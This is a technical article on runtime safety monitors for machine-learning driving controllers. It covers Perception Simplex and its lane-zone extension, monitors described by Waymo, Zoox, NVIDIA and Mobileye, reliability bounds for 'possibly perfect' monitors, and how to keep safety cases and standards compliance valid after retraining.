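| Both | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$ |

The first row contains the safety guarantee. If the controller misses an obstacle and the lane estimates are correct, the monitor protects the car as it did before. In the last row, the car is less safe than before but no less safe than it would be without a monitor. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but whether it is depends on $f_3$. With $f_1 = 0.2$, $f_2 = 0.9$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, the probability of an unsafe command is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with the lane estimates and 92% without a monitor.

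Another theorem shows why the monitor must not use upstream functions. In the paper's model, Perception Simplex reduces the probability of an unsafe command to zero even when an upstream function and the obstacle detector have both failed. If the monitor used the upstream function, this probability would be the chance that the upstream fault disables the monitor, multiplied by the chance that the missed obstacle makes the command unsafe. If those chances were 50% and 90%, the probability would be 45%.

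When the monitor rejects a plan, it can also send the controller the obstacles it has detected and ask for a new plan. The monitor accepts the new plan only if the plan passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the resulting action is always safe, provided that the check never passes an unsafe action and the car always has a safe fallback.

### Three zones and two simulators

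The monitor uses the lane estimates to divide the road into three zones. It brakes to a full stop for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end network (a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands). The road had no other traffic, and the weather was clear. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each configuration ten times.

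When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed every time without a monitor, and each of the two monitors stopped it every time. Even if the runs had been independent, ten demands without a miss would show with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least 74%, and these runs were nearly identical.

When the obstacle was beside the lane, the lane estimates helped the car reach the end of the route in seven of ten runs, compared with one of ten for Perception Simplex. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the other three runs, the lane estimates put the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane, so the monitor braked. The completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without a monitor, because releasing the throttle slows the car.

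TransFuser++ cannot accept obstacles from the monitor, so the researchers tested that link in a second simulator, nuPlan, with a different planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) by changing lanes before the monitor had to brake. The paper gives no result for the same planner without the link, so it is unclear how many of the 29 completed runs were due to the link. No test combined the two links in one car.

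### Are the lanes really independent?

The paper's definition covers only whether one function feeds the other, so it misses a third function that feeds both, which end-to-end networks usually have. TransFuser++, for example, uses shared layers to estimate lanes and detect obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. These layers are upstream of the obstacle detector, and a fault in them can also distort the lane estimates and so reach the monitor. The theorem on upstream functions was meant to exclude this kind of path.

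The zero in the first row of the table still holds, because it applies only when the lane estimates are correct. But they may often be wrong when the detector fails. Suppose the lane estimates put an obstacle in the wrong zone in one frame out of 1,000 overall, but in one out of five frames in which the detector has missed an obstacle, perhaps because low sun has degraded the output of the shared layers. The monitor would then fail in up to 20% of the cases it is meant to handle.

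Bansal and colleagues also argue, regardless of how the network is built, that a car needs correct lanes to drive safely anyway, so assuming correct lanes is like assuming that the brakes work. The analogy is not quite right, because no monitor can stop a car whose brakes have failed, while a lane error may do no harm until the monitor relies on it. An end-to-end network does not have to steer by its own lane output. The car could be driving straight towards a van while the lane estimates, wrong for half a second, place the van in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but the new monitor would only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues say that the link introduces no new failure modes, which is hard to reconcile with the higher probability in the last row of their own comparison.

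The CARLA experiment could not have revealed a correlation between the two kinds of error, because the researchers replaced the car's commands and the lane estimates came from a network that was working normally. A better test would collect real frames in which the network missed an obstacle and count how often its lanes put that obstacle in the wrong zone. If that happened too often, designers could take the lanes from a checked map instead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that software can also find lanes without machine learning, but they warn that such software may be hard to verify too.

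### What developers say they use

Companies that run or supply driverless cars have begun to describe their monitors in public. Waymo now has one that relies on machine learning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes "a separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, this validation layer acts as a "hard backstop". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, as saying that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. (Some of Waymo's competitors are building such systems.)

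It is less clear how separate the layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, also mentions a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer". But the post describes one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, that interprets the sensor data and generates both the car's trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". The onboard software mirrors that model's structure. If the validation layer relies on those signals to locate other road users, it will miss any pedestrian that the main model misses. The layer may have its own perception as well, but neither post mentions any.

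Waymo published the earlier post in the same month as its school-bus recall. A layer that checks the car's driving against traffic law should be able to stop it from illegally passing a school bus, if the layer recognises the bus. Waymo doesn't discuss the buses in either post, so outsiders cannot tell whether the layer lacked the rule, failed to recognise the buses or was not yet checking traffic law.

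Zoox, another robotaxi company, has a collision checker that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to judge the main system's planned trajectory and decide whether to intervene, according to its safety case framework, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). A Zoox job advertisement for a *Senior Software Engineer* describes what appears to be the same system, which processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning and runs in parallel with the main driving system. Because the two systems don't rely on the same list of obstacles, an error in one list would not mislead both, but they could still share sensors or training data. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework reflects the company's own methods and is not an independent certification.

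The chip maker NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which an end-to-end network does the core driving alongside a "parallel classical safety stack". In a diagram from NVIDIA's brief on its safety system, Halos, an end-to-end network produces one driving plan, and a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning produces a fallback. Safety guardrails then choose between the two plans, using signals about anomalies and uncertainty.

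A system described as "classical" may still use machine learning. NVIDIA's safety report associates the older, modular approach with using multiple deep neural networks for perception. A text about Halos on Self Driving Cars 360 describes the guardrail functions, including perception, as deterministic and rule-based. A neural network with fixed weights can also be deterministic, meaning it gives the same output for the same input. To classify this monitor, an assessor would need to know what builds the fallback stack's local model.

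Mobileye has published the logic of its design, called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system produces an output, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the car uses the fallback system's output if it is not. In one Mobileye example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, the result is the same as a majority vote of the three systems.

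A presentation by Mobileye includes a theorem about this arrangement. If each system fails with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of $\epsilon^2$. One can check this by counting. The combination gives a wrong output only if at least two of the three systems fail, so when each fails with probability $\epsilon$, the error is

$$3\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon^3 = 3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3.$$

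If each of the three systems is independently wrong once in 10,000 decisions, the combination is wrong about three times in 100 million. But if just 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail, the combination is wrong about once in a million decisions, more than 30 times as often. Separate sensors make such causes rarer. Mobileye has pursued this approach for years, and in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) it announced two completely separate self-driving systems for one car. But separate sensors do not make the failures independent, and someone would have to measure how often the systems fail together.

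None of the four companies appears to have published such a measurement. Their descriptions also don't give the monitor's coverage, how often it intervenes or how many of its interventions are false alarms. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, but this figure is for the whole car and doesn't show how many crashes, if any, the monitor prevented. An assessor should ask for the results of replays with and without the monitor, and for the number of objects that both systems missed.

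### Monitors that predict the controller's errors

A learned monitor can, without building its own picture of the road, estimate whether the controller is likely to be wrong. When an error is likely, the car slows down or hands over to another system.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built such a monitor for a network that reads speed-limit signs. They took 4,110 images of signs and added haze and blur at five levels each, which gave 25 versions of the set and 102,750 images in total. They measured how accurately the network read each version. If it read more than 70% of the signs correctly, they labelled the conditions as suitable for normal driving. If it read between 40% and 70% correctly, the car would have to limit its speed, and below 40% it would have to stop or hand over to a human. They trained a second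 network to assign individual images to these three bands.

The second network chose the right band for 92% of the test images. This is well above the 60% it would have scored by always answering "normal driving", but the test was easy. The haze and blur were artificial and covered each image evenly, and copies of the same sign could appear in both the training and the test images. The monitor also judges conditions rather than individual readings, so in the top band the sign reader can be wrong about nearly three signs in ten without any warning. Vardal and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of the method and say it needs more realistic tests.

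Many other monitors look for input that differs from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues mention a network that had no category for dogs, so it could not correctly label one crossing the road. But unfamiliar input is not always dangerous, and networks also make mistakes on familiar input. The best image classifier they cite was wrong on about 9% of test images from the same source as its training images. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong answers rather than unusual images.

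Some designers give the monitor access to the controller's internal signals, hoping they contain early signs of trouble. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) tested whether this helps. It measured AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

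| Network | Monitor reads internal signals | Monitor reads only what is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the lanes | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| VAD, which plans the car's path | 0.868 | 0.924 |

For LaneSegNet, the outside monitor used only the network's output. For VAD, it used the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. In both cases it did better than the monitor that used internal signals. Advani concludes that when a monitor predicts failures successfully from internal signals, this does not prove that those signals add anything. Designers can therefore put an error predictor outside the controller without losing accuracy, at least for these two networks.

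Even an AUROC of 0.924 is far too low for a monitor that can apply the brakes. Suppose the risk scores of failures and successes follow two bell curves of equal width. A monitor with this AUROC that flags 95% of failures will also flag about 35% of successes. If the designer limits false alarms to one success in 1,000, the monitor will flag only about 14% of failures. VAD's failures were also defined as large differences between the planned path and the recorded one, which are not the same as crashes, since a path can differ from the recorded one and still be safe.

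Such a predictor could be more useful for mild responses, which need less certainty. Vardal and colleagues' middle band works this way. They also suggest a form of persistence filter that raises a warning only after several high-risk images.

### Layers that end in a conventional monitor

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using a learned monitor without relying on it for the final guarantee. They base this on nuclear power stations, where an operational system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops the plant if it exceeds the limits. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

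In a car, the learned controller would drive, a learned monitor would handle most dangerous situations, and a conventional monitor would brake if both failed. In one example, the controller classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The conventional monitor detects only an obstruction and would brake hard when the car got close. The learned monitor also treats the object as an obstruction, but it reacts earlier and changes lanes, so the passengers avoid the emergency stop.

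The developer then needs only modest confidence in the learned monitor, because its task is to keep emergency stops tolerably rare. Road tests can support the claim that it does.

The design of the learned layer still matters. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements, which differ mainly in where the monitor gets its local model:

| Arrangement | How far engineers can assure it |
|---|---|
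| Conventional backup monitor only | Strongly, but its coverage and its crude interventions need justifying |
| Verified rules applied to the controller's own local model | Not at all, because the monitor misses whatever the controller misses |
| Verified rules applied to a second learned model | Not at all, unless something compares the two models |
| Verified rules applied to one model built by diverse perception systems | Weakly |
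| The previous arrangement plus a conventional backup | Strongly, because of the backup, which also has to act less often |

Diverse perception can mean using different sensors, or different software that reads the same ones. The safety system's local model can also be simpler than the controller's. For example, it might draw an oversized box around every object without identifying it. But the two models will sometimes disagree, and a monitor that brakes at every disagreement will raise many false alarms. Merging the models into one avoids these false alarms but can introduce new errors, as it did in the Uber car in Tempe.

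Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a better way to combine them, in which software uses its local model to predict what the sensors will report next. A large prediction error is a sign that the model is wrong. For example, if a tracked car suddenly vanishes, it may be behind a white lorry that the cameras have failed to distinguish from the clouds. The software can add a possible lorry to the model and slow the car or change lanes while it looks for more evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such a system to justify modest confidence, which is all that the middle layer needs.

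The backup's guarantee covers only the hazards the backup can detect. Suppose a controller has $10^{-4}$ demands per hour, and a conventional brake can handle 30% of them but misses one in 1,000 of those, while a learned monitor prevents the crash in 95% of demands of every kind.

| Monitors in the car | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|
| Conventional brake only | $7.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Learned monitor only | $5.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
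| Both | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

For the 30% of demands that the brake can handle, crashes stay below $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour however badly the learned monitor performs, as long as it doesn't create new hazards. Almost all the remaining crashes come from the other 70%, such as a stopped school bus. The learned monitor has no backup for these demands, so modest confidence in it is not enough. The numbers are invented, but any car whose backup covers a minority of demands will have the same problem.

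Restricting where the car drives can increase the share that the backup covers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may operate, into much narrower "micro-ODDs", each with a conventional monitor suited to it. In dense traffic, a forward radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, cameras with conventional software could look further ahead, and the monitor could control the car's speed instead of stopping it.

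The car then needs a selector to switch between monitors, and the selector must be as trustworthy as the monitors. If it selected the motorway monitor on a city street, the car could lose its protection against a van stopped just ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby think selecting the monitor may be simple enough to do without machine learning. A checked map and the car's position and speed might be enough to tell a motorway from a city street, but not a clear motorway from one with a queue round the next bend.

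## Writing the safety argument and keeping it valid after retraining

Before a car with a learned controller and a monitor goes into service, its developer has to show that the two together are safe enough. Developers usually do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case has to cover the whole car, because a proof about the monitor does not establish how often the controller will need it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) likewise argue that regulators should examine the deployed system, not just the AI model.

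In their 2020 report on road vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues listed what a case for an autonomous system must address at a minimum: what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust it needs, whether it is trustworthy enough to deploy, and whether it will stay trustworthy as conditions change. Retraining makes the last point especially hard to address, because developers collected much of their evidence on the controller that retraining replaces.

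### Five claims and their evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. Their monitor template is for a sensor that uses machine learning, such as a camera that classifies objects. Its first three claims are that the sensor has the required safety property, that guards detect when it leaves its permitted range, and that a recovery action then brings the system back. The fourth is that these three together make the system safe. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this structure unremarkable and concentrate on justifying the fourth claim.

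For a monitor that watches a whole driving system, the developer can set out the argument as five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed the hazards and assigned each one to a safeguard | Hazard analysis, crash records, demands that this controller produces in simulation | The records describe human drivers or older software, and nobody can prove the list complete |
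| The monitor detects the demands it answers for in time | Proof of the detection range, sensor tests in bad weather, replayed crashes | The proof covers only part of the software, and most tests took place in clear weather |
| The fallback manoeuvre prevents the harm | Brake tests with worn tyres, full loads and wet roads; replayed crashes | The car may stop in a dangerous place |
| The monitor adds no unacceptable risk | False alarms per kilometre, collisions from behind in reruns, analysis of faults that could apply the brakes | Too little test driving, and no good figure for the harm of an emergency stop |
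| Other safeguards deal with the remaining hazards | Limits on routes and weather, operating procedures, tests of the controller itself | Nobody is responsible for the hazard, or the safeguard has no evidence behind it |

To combine the claims, the developer can apply the earlier crash-rate formula to each type of hazard. Let $\lambda_h$ be the demand rate for type $h$, $c_h$ the monitor's coverage of that type, and $m$ the rate of crashes that the monitor causes. Then

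$$\text{crash rate} = \sum_h \lambda_h(1-c_h) + m.$$

If the monitor cannot detect a hazard, $c_h$ is zero, and the developer has to show that $\lambda_h$ is low, either because the controller rarely makes that mistake or because the car stays away from places where the mistake could happen. Saying that a hazard is "handled by other means" is therefore a claim about a rate, and it needs as much evidence as the claims about the monitor.

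The templates also call for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. For example, a recording of the monitor missing a pallet would be evidence that the detection claim is false, while the discovery that every test took place on a dry day would only weaken the support for it. The team collected such doubts in workshops with outside experts. The doubts they recorded about monitors include checks that take too long, guards so sensitive that they make the wider system unsafe, and situations that are difficult for both the sensor and its guard. One of their remedies for the last of these is to justify a particular level of dependence between the two and allow for it in the confidence figures, rather than claim independence.

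The designers must first establish that a monitor is feasible. Under the template, this means showing that they can define an operating region that is both safe and useful, in terms easier to assure than the learned component. They can do this with geometry alone for stationary obstacles but not for school buses.

The template has three types of guard. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed limits, as a braking monitor does. A health guard checks for signs of trouble inside the learned component. An environment guard checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. A lidar monitor needs its own environment guard, because its detection claim fails if fog shortens the lidar's range and the car does not slow down.

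### A monitor that is possibly perfect

The argument would be simpler if engineers could claim that the monitor never fails on the hazards it is designed to catch. They can't be certain of this, but they may be fairly confident if the monitor is a simple program. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to use that confidence to estimate the probability that the whole system fails.

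The problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one occasion in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect".

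They use "demand" for every occasion on which the protection has to act, including those the main system handles correctly. For a car, it is clearer to call these occasions *encounters* and to keep "demand" for the ones the controller gets wrong.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the controller fails on an encounter, and $p_B$ the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one encounter on which it would fail. A crash requires the controller to fail and the monitor to be imperfect, since a perfect monitor would have prevented it. Now assume the worst, that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the controller does. Then

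$$P(\text{crash on an encounter}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The controller's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, because imperfection is a fixed fact about the monitor's design. It does not vary between easy and hard encounters, so the controller's failure on one encounter does not make imperfection more likely. Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the monitor's failure rate would be wrong, because a situation that is hard for the controller is often hard for the monitor too.

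Suppose a car meets a stationary obstacle in its lane once every 10 hours, and the controller on its own would hit one in 1,000 of them. The controller then places $10^{-4}$ demands on the monitor per hour. If the engineers are 99% confident that the monitor is perfect for such obstacles, $p_B$ is 0.01 and the bound is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$ per encounter, or $10^{-6}$ per hour.

Littlewood and Rushby then add an allowance, $C$, for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements. They suggest $10^{-5}$ as a plausible and cautious value, which doubles the result:

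| | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| With the monitor, $p_B = 10^{-2}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| The same, plus the allowance for common causes | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| With $p_B = 10^{-4}$, plus the allowance | $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The last row assumes a hundred times less doubt about the monitor, but the crash rate only halves, because the allowance for common causes accounts for nearly all of what remains. The crash rate from this hazard alone is still ten times the target of $10^{-7}$ per hour.

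$2 \times 10^{-6}$ is an average over what the engineers believe, so the fleet's actual crash rate may be different. Leaving common causes aside, there is a 99% chance that the monitor prevents every crash of this kind and a 1% chance that, in the worst case, it prevents none. Every car in the fleet has the same monitor, so if the engineers are wrong about it, they are wrong about all of the cars.

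The result is particularly useful for a controller that keeps changing. Coverage can change with training, as the CARLA experiment showed, but $p_B$ depends only on the monitor. If a retrained controller hits one obstacle in 500 instead of one in 1,000, the engineers double $p_A$ and leave $p_B$ unchanged.

### What it takes to claim perfection

The evidence for a small $p_B$ includes a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests that found no failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible. If a test for the safety case reveals a single failure, the claim no longer holds, and they say the developer must then replace the whole channel.

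Testing alone may add little. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain, a long run without failures could mean that a program is perfect, or just that it fails extremely rarely. With only weak assumptions about which was more likely beforehand, even an endless run of successes might not raise confidence in perfection. They therefore also accept a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose probability of failure is below some tiny value $\varepsilon$. If $p_B$ is now the probability that the monitor is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

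$$p_A\,p_B + \varepsilon\,(1-p_B).$$

For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-4}$ gives a 99% chance of no failure over its lifetime. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year for five years with one encounter every 10 hours, would have 1.5 million encounters. For the same 99% chance, the fleet would need an $\varepsilon$ of about $7 \times 10^{-9}$, which no feasible test could establish directly. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* examines another possible source of confidence, the record of earlier systems of the same kind.

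The basic result also assumes that either channel can bring the system to a safe state. For a car, this means the monitor can override the controller and stopping is safe. "Perfect" must therefore cover the brakes and the fallback as well as the software. A monitor that cannot stop the car in time when a pedestrian steps out 13 metres ahead is imperfect for that hazard, even if its code is correct.

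False alarms need a separate claim because a monitor that never misses an obstacle may still brake for steam. When Littlewood and Rushby add up the risks of both kinds of failure, the rarity of real emergencies reduces the risk from missed emergencies but not the risk from needless activations. Confidence that the monitor never misses an obstacle therefore does not support the fourth claim in the table.

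### Perfect against an incomplete specification

Engineers prove software correct against a written specification, but Littlewood and Rushby call software perfect only if it has the safety properties that the specification should have contained. A monitor can therefore meet its specification and still miss hazards that the specification omits.

They illustrate the danger with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers between tanks was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that warning unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms.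 The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the separate device should always be able to trigger the warning.

Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check the claims in the safety case for the whole system, rather than the detailed requirements of the component it watches. For example, a car's monitor should check that the car can stop before an obstacle. If it checked only that the planner delivers a valid path ten times a second, it would miss any valid path that leads into a van.

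Even a good specification for avoiding obstacles omits the rule against passing a stopped school bus. An obstacle monitor is certain to be imperfect for that hazard, so $p_B$ is 1 and the product equals $p_A$. The safety case therefore has to apply the formula to each hazard separately. A developer who proved the monitor perfect for obstacles and then multiplied the controller's total failure rate by 0.01 would be claiming protection against illegal passes that the monitor does not provide.

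### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in the electronics of road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Its rules for *decomposition*, or dividing a requirement between two parts of a system, allow engineers to meet a level D requirement with one part built to level D and another built under ordinary quality management. This seems ideal for pairing a conventional monitor, as the level D part, with a learned controller.

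However, the two parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to satisfy the original requirement on its own. A lidar monitor may be able to satisfy "do not hit a stationary obstacle more than half a metre high" below its speed limit, but it cannot satisfy "do not hit pedestrians", so the developer cannot use it to relax that requirement for the controller.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. If a network works as built but fails to recognise someone lying in the road, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by performance limits and incomplete specifications. With a learned controller, these will probably account for most of the situations in which the monitor has to intervene.

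The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole safety argument. It divides the top-level claim into safety within the intended operating conditions and safety outside them. The first version dates from July 2022, and version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

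| Document | What it asks for | Credit for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Independent parts that each meet the original requirement | Lower integrity level for the controller, for that requirement only |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A search for dangerous scenarios, known and unknown, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | No fixed credit; the developer has to show how much the monitor reduces the risk |
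| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | A safety case for the autonomous product, independent assessment and in-service measurements | No fixed credit; the safety case has to justify it |
| ASTM F3269 (2021 revision), for aircraft | An assured monitor and recovery function around a complex, untrusted one | Less assurance for the complex function, if the assured parts keep the aircraft within safe limits |
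| SACE (version 1.1, 2026) | Validated hazardous scenarios, safety requirements at each level of design, and analysis of common causes | No fixed credit; the monitor is part of the design argument |

The aircraft standard most closely matches the idea of a monitor over an untrusted controller, but it is easiest to apply where a few measurements define safe flight, such as for a drone in a block of airspace. None of the five documents gives a coverage figure. Committees revise standards every few years, so a safety case should name the edition it follows.

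Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to work done before deployment and leave safety management during operation to other guidance. A developer who follows SACE still needs a procedure for updates.

### A procedure for each update

An old controller's safe mileage is poor evidence for a new one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe bootstrapping, in which a small fleet's first year of safe driving helps to justify a larger fleet in the second. With the 95% prior confidence described earlier, about 10,000 failure-free test hours could support a first year of 100,000 hours. But future operation must resemble the past, and the developer has to account for software updates. Bootstrapping suits an unchanged conventional monitor much better than a controller that changes every few months.

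For each new version of the controller, the developer can do the following:

1. **Record what has changed.** New weights affect the demands. New brakes affect the fallback, and a new city may add hazards to the list.
2. **Regenerate the demands.** Run the new controller without the monitor on a large sample of simulated traffic, including scenarios that the developers never used for training or tuning.
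3. **Sort the demands by hazard type** and replay them with the monitor to measure its coverage of each type.
4. **Calculate the rate of missed demands** for each type, meaning crashes per hour that the monitor failed to prevent, and compare it with the old version's.
5. **Rerun ordinary trips with the monitor on** to count false alarms and the crashes that the monitor causes.
6. **Release or hold.** Release the update only if every rate is below a limit that the developer set in advance, with an allowance for chance, and the total is acceptable.

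Here is an invented result, with 10 million simulated hours for each version (about six weeks of driving for 10,000 simulated cars).

| Hazard type | Old: demands | Old: missed | New: demands | New: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 600 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Cut-in | 200 | 10 | 120 | 6 |
| Crossing traffic | 100 | 40 | 180 | 72 |
| Pedestrian | 100 | 30 | 60 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 81 | 460 | 96 |

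With the new controller, the monitor misses 72 demands from crossing traffic, up from 40. It still misses 40% of these demands, and the new controller produces 80% more of them. Chance alone would produce this difference only about three times in 1,000, but the rise in missed demands of all types, from 81 to 96, could easily be chance. A developer would release the update if they looked only at the total number of demands, which fell by 54%, and the monitor's coverage of each type, which is the same as before or slightly better.

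The developer should hold this update and find out why the car gets into more trouble at junctions. Alternatively, it could release the update only on routes without such junctions, where the new version is better on every measure. But holding an update leaves the old version on the road with its own faults. If the update corrects a serious fault, the developer may have to restrict or stop the old version.

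A short test can make a bad update look harmless. With a tenth of the simulated driving, the developer would expect about four missed crossing demands from the old version and seven from the new one, and could not tell whether the difference was due to chance. Finding "no significant increase" is therefore a weak reason to release an update. Even having no missed demands for stationary obstacles shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. The invented car is far from the target of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all crashes, and a developer whose car was closer to it would need much longer runs.

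Retraining can also change the monitor if it relies on the controller's own confidence score. Bloomfield and colleagues note that engineers have to recalibrate the threshold for such a score after any change to the network. They describe a black-box alternative, in which software makes small changes to the input, concentrating on the features that matter most to the answer, and counts how often the answer stays the same. This works with any version of the network, but engineers still need evidence that a stable answer is likely to be correct.

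### Measurements in service

The tests before release rely on assumptions about brakes, weather, other drivers and the simulator. *Safety performance indicators* test those assumptions on the road. Each one attaches a measurable threshold to a claim in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby note that UL 4600 has extensive requirements for these indicators.

| Claim | Possible indicator |
|---|---|
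| The hazard list is complete | Incidents and close calls that fit no listed hazard |
| The monitor detects obstacles in time | Solid objects that the monitor first detected closer than its guaranteed range |
| The fallback works | Measured braking and brake delay, compared with the assumed values |
| The monitor adds no unacceptable risk | False alarms per 1,000 km, and how closely other cars were following |
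| Other safeguards handle the rest | Illegal passes per 1,000 stopped school buses |

The pattern of violations helps to locate the cause. If one car keeps passing within a metre of pedestrians, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does it, the fault is probably in the design or the safety case. Some indicators, such as close passes, can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, while others, such as injuries, reveal it only afterwards.

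The monitor's intervention rate is the easiest of these measurements to collect, and it shows changes quickly. In the earlier example of 1,000 robotaxis with about 300 emergency stops a day, a 20% rise after an update would be clear within a day or two. By contrast, at $10^{-7}$ crashes per hour, the same fleet would have one crash roughly every four and a half years.

But the intervention rate leaves out demands that the monitor misses. Suppose that in a million kilometres the old controller produces 100 demands, of which the monitor recognises 95, and the monitor also raises 900 false alarms, for a total of 995 interventions. Over the same distance, the new controller produces 40 demands, of which the monitor recognises 20, and false alarms stay at 900. Interventions fall by about 8%, to 920, but missed demands rise from 5 to 20.

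A falling intervention rate could also mean the car is driving in better weather, or the controller has learned to avoid whatever triggers the monitor. A rising rate could mean the controller is worse, or a new lidar detects hazards the old one missed. To separate some of these causes, the developer can sort interventions by hazard type and check a sample of recordings to see which interventions were needed.

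The operator needs another way to find demands that the monitor never recognised. It can search the recordings for close calls in which the monitor did nothing, such as a vehicle crossing less than a second ahead of the car, and replay them to see what would have happened without the last-moment luck. If a close call belongs to a hazard type the monitor is supposed to cover, the engineers have to reopen the detection claim. If it fits no type on the list, they have to add one, assign it to a safeguard and include it in the tests for the next update. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults in this way makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps driving in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.
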